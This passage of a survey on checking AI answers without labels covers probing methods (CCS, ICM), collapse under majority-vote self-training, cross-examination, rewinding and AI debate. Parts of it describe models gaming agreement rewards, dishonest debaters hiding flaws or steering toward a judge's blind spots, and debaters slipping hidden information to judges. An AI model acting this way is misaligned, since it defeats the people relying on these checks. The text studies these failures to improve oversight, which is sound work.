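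Some researchers have used consistency to look for what a model knows rather than to check what it answers. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. It turns each yes/no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A small program called a probe then converts the activations for each statement into a probability that it is true. Training adjusts only the probe, without using any labels, to minimise this loss:

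loss = (p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

The probe assigns probabilities p₁ and p₂ to the "yes" and "no" statements. The first term penalizes the probe when these don't sum to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term is meant to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, as *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains. The table shows the loss for four probes on a question whose answer is yes.

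| Probe | p₁ | p₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| True and false swapped | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Accepts both statements | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.94 |

A probe that swaps true and false gets the same loss as the correct probe, so researchers have to decide separately which end of the scale means "true". In experiments, they often use labels to do this.

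Besides swapping true and false, a CCS probe can learn a feature unrelated to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary yes/no features of the questions satisfy the CCS loss as well as truth does. Suppose half the questions contain the word "banana". A probe could assign the "yes" statement probability 1 when the word appears and 0 when it doesn't, and do the opposite for the "no" statement. Its loss would be zero, although it had learned only which questions contain the word.

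Real probes do learn such features. In the talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, one of the researchers described an example where the task was to classify the topic of a text, for instance as a company or an animal. The prompt included a character called Alice, an anti-capitalist who answers incorrectly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half of the probes learned the feature corresponding to Alice instead of the truth. Such a probe is a small version of the human simulator, because it finds what somebody in the text believes rather than what the model knows.

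In early tests on ten varied datasets, CCS was more accurate than asking the model directly. But Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as unsupervised methods that don't use the special structure of knowledge. This suggests that the negation check contributed little, and that CCS worked when truth happened to be the most prominent difference between the examples.

### Labels that predict one another

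Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looks for a coherent set of labels instead. Given a list of claims, it tries to label each one true or false so as to maximise:

score = α × (predictability of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

Predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others, as a sum of log probabilities, and α sets its weight. Labelling every claim "true" would make the labels very predictable, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same sum. ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or revises one at a time. After each change, it repairs any contradictions it finds. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally others so that the search doesn't get stuck. The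 developers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

The rule against contradictions can expose a swap of true and false if a question has several wrong answers, because the swap would label them all true even though only one answer can be. The rule can't expose a swap when the task is to choose the better of two responses, because it only forbids labeling each response better than the other, and the swapped labels don't do that. Here, only the model's understanding of words such as "better" can keep the labels the right way round.

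In the first tests, which used models from Meta's Llama 3 family, ICM matched training on correct labels at checking solutions to school maths problems and recognising common misconceptions. It did better than training on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. In another test, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60% of the time, while the model was right about 80% of the time with ICM, the same as with correct labels. This is good evidence that coherence can recover knowledge that people can't supply.

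Wen and colleagues also designed a task that they expected ICM to fail. They invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better without telling it about this preference. ICM did no better than chance. The correct labels were perfectly coherent, but so were labels based on ordinary ideas of good poetry, which the model was more likely to find. ICM therefore depends on the right concept being salient to the model.

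### When something else is more prominent than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argued that the earlier tests were too easy because truth was usually the most prominent feature, about half the examples were true, and every question had an answer. They built datasets that lacked these advantages and used them to test a range of methods with two Llama 3.1 models. The methods included CCS, bootstrapped prompting, and probes trained on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger. Bootstrapped prompting is a less compute-intensive relative of ICM in which the model labels some examples, then uses those labels as a guide to label more.

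One maths dataset paired a right solution with a wrong one for each problem. A version of it added a sentence in which a professor gives the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The sentence contains no information about which solution is right, but it lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changes that were probably less prominent did less harm. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense changed it by less than 2.

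The results on political statements were worse. The statements came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and each had two labels, one for accuracy and one for political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method's output matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. A user who didn't already know which statements were accurate could easily have mistaken a consistent classifier of political leaning for a fact-checker.

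Imbalanced training data had more mixed effects. When all the maths solutions in the training set were wrong, CCS surprisingly did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. When they were all right, it did significantly worse. Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods could distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They measured this by the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for rare failures, since most of the available examples will be harmless. A probe trained instead on easy labelled questions scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

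For the last test, they mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and intermediate scores to the politics. They measured relative confidence as:

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores ÷ variance of all the scores

This calculation gives the two kinds of claim equal weight. The result is near 100% if a method is confident only about maths, and 50% if its scores have the same distribution for both kinds. Every method without access to the correct labels scored below 60%, even though some ranked right maths solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time. Confident scores were therefore little help in recognising questions that had an answer.

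Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least one would track the truth. They weighted each probe either by its agreement with the rest or by its performance on easy labelled questions. On the political statements, some ensembles were the only methods whose labels matched accuracy more closely than political leaning. But no ensemble did well on all the datasets, and rescaling the probes so that none could dominate worsened results on the maths problems with the professor.

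They also tried a method from Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, which groups similar examples and adjusts each group separately to remove distracting features. It made no appreciable difference on the problems with the professor. Canavan and colleagues could detect all these failures only because they had labels for their test questions. They point out that in real use, a method of this kind could fail without anyone noticing.

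### When agreement becomes the reward

A model might pass a check for the wrong reason by accident, but this is more likely if developers reward it for passing. In majority-vote training, the model answers each question many times and gets a reward of 1 for every answer that matches the most common one, and 0 for the rest. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. This method needs no labels, so in principle developers could use questions that nobody can answer.

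In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model this way, with 32 answers per question. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on correct answers, and its accuracy on new problems peaked at roughly double its starting level. On a set of 17,398 competition problems, however, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The reward rose suddenly at the same time. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

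This behaviour is an optimal solution to the task the developers set, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself and so gets the maximum reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model could do this by answering "0" to every maths problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it moved towards a single output that maximised agreement. Once a model always agrees with itself, its agreement is no longer evidence that an answer is correct, because right and wrong answers pass equally often.

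Rewarding a model's confidence in its own answers, another common substitute for labels, has a similar result. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared a range of rewards that a model generates for itself, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. They explain this as sharpening, in which training strengthens the model's existing preferences. Sharpening improves accuracy when the model's favourite answers are usually right and reduces it otherwise.

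A model can become more consistent without collapsing completely. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared training by majority voting with training on correct answers, using the same test questions. A 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three maths benchmarks rose from 33% to 52% with majority voting and to 79% with correct answers, though the 79% is partly inflated because the model was learning the answers to the test questions. With majority voting, agreement among the model's answers rose significantly faster, and accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its limit.

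A model can also settle on wrong answers to individual questions early in training. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once the model gave one option a probability of at least 95%. In the sets trained for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions switched to another option. When two options start with similar probabilities, chance differences in the first few samples can determine which one wins. A model that gives the same answer every time after such training may therefore have reached that answer largely by luck.

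### Why wrong rewards often work

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why majority-vote training can work even when some majorities are wrong. Each training step sums the adjustments from many questions, all of which change the same parameters. At practical batch sizes, a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the adjustments from wrong majorities push the model in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out, while those from right majorities reinforce each other.

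They tested this by computing how different rewards would adjust a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using the same sampled answers each time. They began with correct rewards and made some of them wrong, either at random or by a length-based rule that made the errors favour the same kind of answer on every question. The table shows how well the expected adjustment matched the correct one, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and a negative number means partly opposite.

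| Share of wrong rewards | Errors at random | Errors by a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(The true value can't exceed 1, but estimates can.) If the errors are random, the expected adjustment is (1 − 2ε) times the correct one, where ε is the share of wrong rewards. With 30% of rewards wrong, the model should learn in the right direction at 40% of the speed. If the errors follow a shared rule instead, the same number of them moves the model slightly in the wrong direction. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the answers, and the resulting adjustment had a match of 0.997 with the correct one, so the errors behaved like random ones.

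The model can even correct a wrong majority by learning from other questions. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 20 steps, then tested it on 66 hard problems it hadn't trained on, all of which the majority had previously answered wrong. The majority was now right on 13 of them, about three times the number expected from sampling the answers again.

These results are encouraging for scattered mistakes, but not for consistent errors. If a model has learned a widespread misconception, or reports what people would believe, its wrong answers to many questions share a cause and may push its parameters in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail in such cases. Even in their own short runs, training on correct answers did better. On a 500-problem benchmark, it raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 75% to 85%, compared with 77% for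 majority-vote training.

The errors were also slightly related, since over nine training steps they accumulated slightly faster than random errors would. The small part they share may matter in longer training if *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) correctly explains why training collapses. The paper starts from a finding by He and colleagues that training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but went wrong on 512 or more.

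In Ding's mathematical model, each of N problems has two possible answers. Each problem has a parameter of its own, and one further parameter affects them all, such as a general preference for a particular answer. A problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared one collects signal from every problem. With more problems, each takes longer to settle on its own answer, which leaves more time for the shared preference to grow and overwhelm them. Collapse occurs above a critical number of problems:

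critical number ≈ ln(1/δ) ÷ (λ² × G)

δ is the size of the chance imbalance that starts the process, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, and G is larger when the model is initially less certain. In Ding's simulations, the numerator was about 2.6. If the model initially gives its most common answer to each problem 62% of the time, G is about 0.51, and the critical number is about 500 if λ is 0.1 and about 130 if λ is 0.2. These values of λ are illustrative, since nobody has measured a single equivalent figure for a large language model. If that initial rate is above about 79%, the model never collapses in this way, however many problems there are.

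Ding also trained a small neural network by majority vote. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This makes the explanation more convincing, although the network was far simpler than a language model. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes the stronger claim that majority voting inevitably leads to the same answer to every question when problems share parameters, and it proposes adjusting the reasoning that leads to an answer but not the answer itself. The stable runs on small datasets suggest that "inevitably" is too strong, at least for training of ordinary length.

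Developers can stop training before the collapse. To find the right moment, Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model on a small set of labelled questions. Developers can also reward a majority answer only when a separate check confirms it, as *JURY-RL* (2026) does with formal proofs. In its experiments, a version that still rewarded the majority answer when the proof failed did worse than plain majority voting.

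A developer without labels or proofs can't rule out consistent errors just by checking that a model doesn't give the same answer to every problem. Ding added a reward bonus for keeping answers evenly spread across different problems. With a large enough bonus, the network stopped giving one answer to everything, but it then collapsed into another shared pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still suffered. Monitoring only the balance of its answers would not have revealed this failure.

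## Cross-examination and debate

Testers usually write their consistency checks before they see any answers, so the checks miss consistent errors. A questioner who chooses each question after hearing the last answer is more likely to find them. If a witness claims to have been at home all evening, for example, a lawyer can follow up by asking what was on television.

In cross-examination, an examiner questions one model and looks for contradictions. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer before a judge, who in some versions can ask questions. In debate, two models argue for different answers, and each can attack the other's arguments. Consultancy gives the judge an argument as well as an answer, but both come from the model under test. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to look for mistakes. If the opponent is as capable as the model it attacks, it may find mistakes that the judge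 would miss.

### Questioning one model

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model cross-examine another. The examiner asks its first questions, asks follow-ups until it has no more or reaches a limit of five turns, and then gives a verdict. In their example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the model answers Hymenaeus. It also answers that Hera is the wife of Zeus and the goddess of marriage. The examiner asks a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, then concludes that the original claim was wrong.

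They tested this on questions with known answers, using models of the time such as GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The examiner rejected over 70% of the wrong claims, and over 80% of the claims it rejected were wrong. On one dataset, 53.3% of ChatGPT's claims were right. If the two rates there were exactly 70% and 80%, the examiner would have passed about 85% of the right claims and 30% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8.

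The examiner caught the mistake about Hera because the model gave the right answer when asked again. If the model had described the myths to match its mistake, the examiner would have found no contradiction. The examiner's own knowledge might still have helped, but Cohen and colleagues often used the same model in both roles, so the examiner often had the same beliefs as the model it questioned.

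Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Examiner*, tried to improve the questions used in cross-examination. Their program breaks a model's explanation into short statements, turns those that bear on the model's answer into yes/no questions, and works out which reply would be consistent with the explanation. In one example, a Jewish person at a charity dinner is donating items for auction while a Sikh person hands out flyers. Asked who is giving, the model chose the Sikh person, although its explanation mentioned that the Jewish person was giving items. One of the program's questions was "Is donating items giving?" Answering yes would contradict the model's choice.

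People rated the follow-up questions for 20 such scenarios. The best version of the program earned top marks in 45.0% of its attempts, compared with 38.3% for the best method that used a language model alone. The program produced no usable question in 30% of attempts, compared with 6.7% for the language model, but a tester can detect these failures automatically. Among the usable questions, 64% of the program's and 41% of the language model's earned top marks. The ratings measure the quality of the questions, not how many errors they exposed.

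### Separated witnesses and rewinding

A model that remembers earlier questions can adjust its later answers to fit. A tester can prevent this by questioning copies of the model in separate conversations, as detectives question suspects in separate rooms. The suspects may have agreed on a story, but they can't change it together once the questions start. Separation can matter a great deal. Andrews and Sarkar found that the incoherence in one model's probabilities almost disappeared when they asked all their questions in one session.

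*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) turns the separate questioning of witnesses into a method with a mathematical guarantee. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The model then has no memory of the first question, so one model can stand in for any number of separated witnesses.

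Suppose a model has read hundreds of pages of company records and concluded that the company broke a certain law. On the way it answered thousands of small questions that call for human judgement. An expert could answer any one of them but not all of them. In simplified form, the procedure is:

1. The model settles on an answer to every small question, and the tester saves its state.
2. The model proves to the tester that its conclusion follows from those answers.
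3. The tester picks a few of the small questions at random. For each one, the tester restores the saved state, asks for the model's answer and compares it with the expert's.

Rewinding prevents the model from tailoring its answers to questions it has already heard, so each answer depends only on what the model had settled before the questioning began.

The method requires the conclusion to be robust, meaning that it stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the answers change. If the model's conclusion is wrong but follows from its answers, then more than a fraction ε of those answers must be wrong, and:

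chance that t random picks miss every wrong answer ≤ (1 − ε)ᵗ

If ε is 10%, 44 picks bring this below 1%, whether the model answered a thousand small questions or a billion. In the full theorem, a right conclusion always passes and a wrong one passes with probability at most 1/3, even if the model has unlimited computing power, so the likelihood ratio is at least 3. The tester makes fresh random choices in each run, so five runs raise the ratio to at least 3⁵, or 243. The tester can know this bound without any labels, which is rare among the checks considered so far.

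The guarantee has several conditions besides robustness. The model must have no memory outside the saved state, since a file it could write to and read later would defeat the method. Someone must also specify the task as an exact computation that consults the expert along the way. A conclusion counts as "right" if this computation would reach it with the expert's answers, so if the expert is systematically wrong, the tester may end up with proof of a false conclusion.

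In a small experiment, Guan and colleagues replaced the expert with a program that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million of these guesses, and the tester needed to check only about 76 of them. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a tester could have estimated a simple majority just as well without the model, by checking a similar number of guesses chosen at random. The method should be more useful for computations in which later questions depend on earlier answers.

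The robustness condition comes from *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), which gives methods for questioning a single model without rewinding it, though they require more work from the tester. A method with only one model needs some such condition, because if a conclusion depends on every small answer being right, the tester has to check them all. Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural condition for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that a few of their answers could overturn is unreliable, and a tester can add redundancy by asking several people. Debate doesn't need this condition, but it assumes that one of two powerful models argues for the truth.

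### How a judge can settle a long argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate mainly as a way of training models. Two models state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks a winner, and each model learns to win. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true is an empirical question, and that the answer may depend on the setting.

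The full case for an answer may include thousands of points and replies, but a debate can be short because the debaters follow only one line of argument, continuing on the point they still dispute. "AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The choice now depends on the passport, so the judge doesn't hear the other arguments for either place.

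Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how a judge can catch a lie about a calculation that is too long to repeat. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob asks how many are in each half. Her two numbers have to add up to seven, so at least one must be false. She gives four for 1 to 8, which is right, and three for 9 to 16, which is wrong. Bob challenges the wrong half, and she has to divide it again. After four divisions she is claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that it is 3 × 5. For a billion numbers, this would take 30 divisions. If Alice had said six, Bob would have had no false half to challenge.

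Irving and colleagues also proved a general result about which problems a judge can settle if the judge can do only quick calculations. Alone, the judge can settle problems that are quick to solve. If one model supplies an answer and evidence, the judge can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check. If two models debate perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, because people are not algorithms and no real model debates perfectly.

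"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits from random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest model and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The lying model could choose unhelpful pixels but couldn't change their values.

Perfect play is a strong assumption, since it gives the honest side unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) weakened this assumption by designing debates in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing power. However, the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form a person could judge, so they can no longer go straight to the disputed part.

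### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob can always tell which half is wrong. In other debates, he may know that a conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake. Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion in 100 plausible-looking steps, one of which is false. If Bob has to challenge one step and picks at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the false one. He can't just tell the judge there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

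Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020 after it arose naturally in experiments. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard ones with little effort, while the honest opponent faces a practically impossible search.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by changing Bob's task. Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now gives each a probability instead of choosing one to attack. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

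In the example, Bob could give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are true is about 37%, so the argument fails without Bob naming the false step. Alice can defeat him only by finding a step where his probability is clearly wrong. She can't do this reliably if she can't tell the false step from the true ones either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using not much more computing power than she does.

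Some honest arguments will also fail under this protocol. If all 100 steps are true, Bob's estimate of 99% for each is only one percentage point too low, but it cuts the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. For example, an argument that a program works because it passes many overlapping tests can still hold if there is some doubt about each test. A long chain of reasoning in which every step is essential seems much less likely to be stable.

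Alice needs only one stable argument, but she may not be able to find one for some true conclusions, and the protocol will reject these. Instability therefore lowers recall, but it does not make the judge accept more false conclusions. Stability was difficult to define correctly. The definition caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

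### Debates with hidden and visible evidence

The theory describes what ideal debaters could achieve, but experiments with real models have had mixed results. In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave the debaters a passage that the judge couldn't read. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about the passage, and the judges did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. That year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also ran debates on tasks such as maths and coding, in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

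*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage of debate also shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of the early gains seem to have come from showing the judge evidence they couldn't otherwise see. This matters for questions that nobody can answer, because there is often no hidden passage to quote from, and the judge may have all the evidence and still not know what follows from it.

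Elasky and colleagues studied such a case with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debates, a second copy of that model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares debate with consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the proposer. The scores are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. The last column gives the share of a sample of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what it had heard.

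| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
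| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, although the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these three pairs, the judges approved 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. For a judge that had approved 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a change of that size would raise the likelihood ratio from 3 to between 4.0 and 4.5.

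Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Neither condition held for the two pairs that gained nothing, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule. Testing whether a critic is better than a judge requires known answers.

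The exchange of arguments seems to have contributed little. For the three pairs that benefited, debates that stopped after the opening statements gave the same verdict as full debates 94% to 99% of the time, and the judges scored within 3 points of the critic's own score. The judge was helped mostly by one good critique from a stronger model. A second proposer arguing for its own solution did not help in the same way on the coding problems.

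### People and weaker models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on beliefs about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, and gave each statement to a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to defend. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words. Each judge chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic. The table shows how often the judges were right. The model judges in it had no belief added to their instructions.

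| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes, only those for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. In a separate group of people who heard a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

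The improvement among people is encouraging but less impressive than it looks. Guessing between two statements gives 50% accuracy, so the debate group would have gained almost 9 of its 16 points by tossing a coin after the debate. Its final accuracy was only 9 points above that of the consultancy group. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that chance could easily produce such a gap. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is a weak check, picking a true statement only about 1.4 times as often as a false one. More confident judges did better. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, or three times as often as they were wrong, but they made only 28% of the judgements.

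The results of the two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether debate helps weaker models judge stronger ones. Elasky and colleagues found large gains over consultancy for three of their five pairs. Carro and colleagues found few gains, and with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate was no better than consultancy.

The judges' prior knowledge probably explains part of the difference. Most of the models in the second study were right at least 84% of the time before the debate, perhaps because the facts were in their training data, so debate could improve their accuracy only a little and could also reduce it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also fit their results for people. The judges in the first study had more to learn, especially on the logic puzzles.

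The second model also had a different role in each study. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, so an objection was itself evidence that the solution was wrong. Carro and colleagues assigned one debater to defend the truth and the other to defend a falsehood, so a judge could learn nothing from their disagreement and had to rely on the quality of their arguments. The first study may therefore mainly show the value of a stronger model's second opinion, while the second is a purer test of whether arguing exposes the truth.

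Finally, a judge can check an objection to a program by working through an example, and an objection to a logic puzzle by testing the proposed rule on the grid. A judge reading two confident accounts of past aviation policy has no such test, which is closer to the situation of someone judging an answer that nobody can confirm. This difference may mean that debate helps when it leads the judge to something they can check, as in the prime-counting example. The two studies can't confirm this because they differ in too many ways, and neither varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

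### Shared mistakes and selective truths

Debate is least likely to help when both debaters believe the same falsehood. If they are free to choose their answers, they may both give the wrong one, and the judge will have no dispute to settle. Elasky and colleagues saw signs of this in their critics, which erred mostly by approving wrong solutions rather than by inventing objections to right ones, especially on the logic puzzles. The proposer and critic were copies of the same model, but using another company's model as the critic would probably solve only part of the problem, because different companies' models also make correlated errors.

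Assigning the positions guarantees that one debater defends the truth, but that debater may not believe it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured what four models believed about 145 moral dilemmas and other disputed questions, then had them debate. The models were more persuasive when they defended positions they believed. If that also holds for questions of fact, a shared false belief would give the wrong side an advantage. The evidence is indirect because these questions had no correct answers, and mixed because a model that compared individual arguments gave higher ratings to those that went against the debater's beliefs.

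A supporter of debate could reply that debaters don't have to be sincere. Because training rewards winning, a debater might search for flaws even in a claim it believes, as a defence lawyer does. This is a good answer if the debater can find the flaw. If it can't, the judge faces the obfuscated arguments problem again, except that neither debater suspects a flaw exists.

The judge may share the false belief. In the 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues instructed the judges, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, to hold false beliefs about the topics. Debate lowered the judges' accuracy from 13% to 8%, while hearing a single consultant raised it from 11% to 21%. Letting several copies discuss the debate didn't reliably help. In panels of three copies, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels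 made up of different models, where a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 18.7% of the time and a wrong answer 25.8% of the time.

Even an honest debater that wins with the right answer can mislead the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* proves this for a mathematical model of debate in which one side makes a long series of numerical estimates and the other can challenge any that are too far off. The rules allow small errors, so a debater can shift its estimates slightly in a chosen direction and still win. Each shift conveys very little information, but the total that the debater can convey about an unrelated question grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper's partial remedy is to look for small deviations that persist over many rounds, which requires more work from the judge.

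The result shows that a judge who reaches the correct verdict may still draw wrong conclusions about other things, not that selective evidence leads to wrong verdicts. For example, a debater could win a debate about whether a drug works by citing only true findings, chosen to make the judge also think the drug is safer than it is. The opponent has no reason to correct that impression if safety can't affect who wins. Someone who uses a debate to validate an answer should therefore accept only that answer and treat anything else learned from the transcript as unchecked.

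Debaters can also exploit the judge's weaknesses to win with a wrong answer. Suppose a judge is wrong about only one in a thousand of the simple claims on which debates end. The judge would be very reliable if those claims came up at random, but a dishonest debater who knows which ones the judge gets wrong can try to steer every debate towards one of them. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues found in 2026 that training models to debate before a weaker judge improved their mathematical reasoning but also taught them to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that same year that debate training reduced such exploitation compared with a standard method that also uses a model's ratings as the reward. In the experiment with human judges, the researchers chose the statements that debaters had to argue for, so its accuracy figures don't show how accurately people would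 judge a debater that could choose the claim most likely to fool them.

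## Sub-claims and proofs that can be checked

Debate seems to help most when it leads the judge to something the judge can check. The judge can check some answers without a debate, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute.

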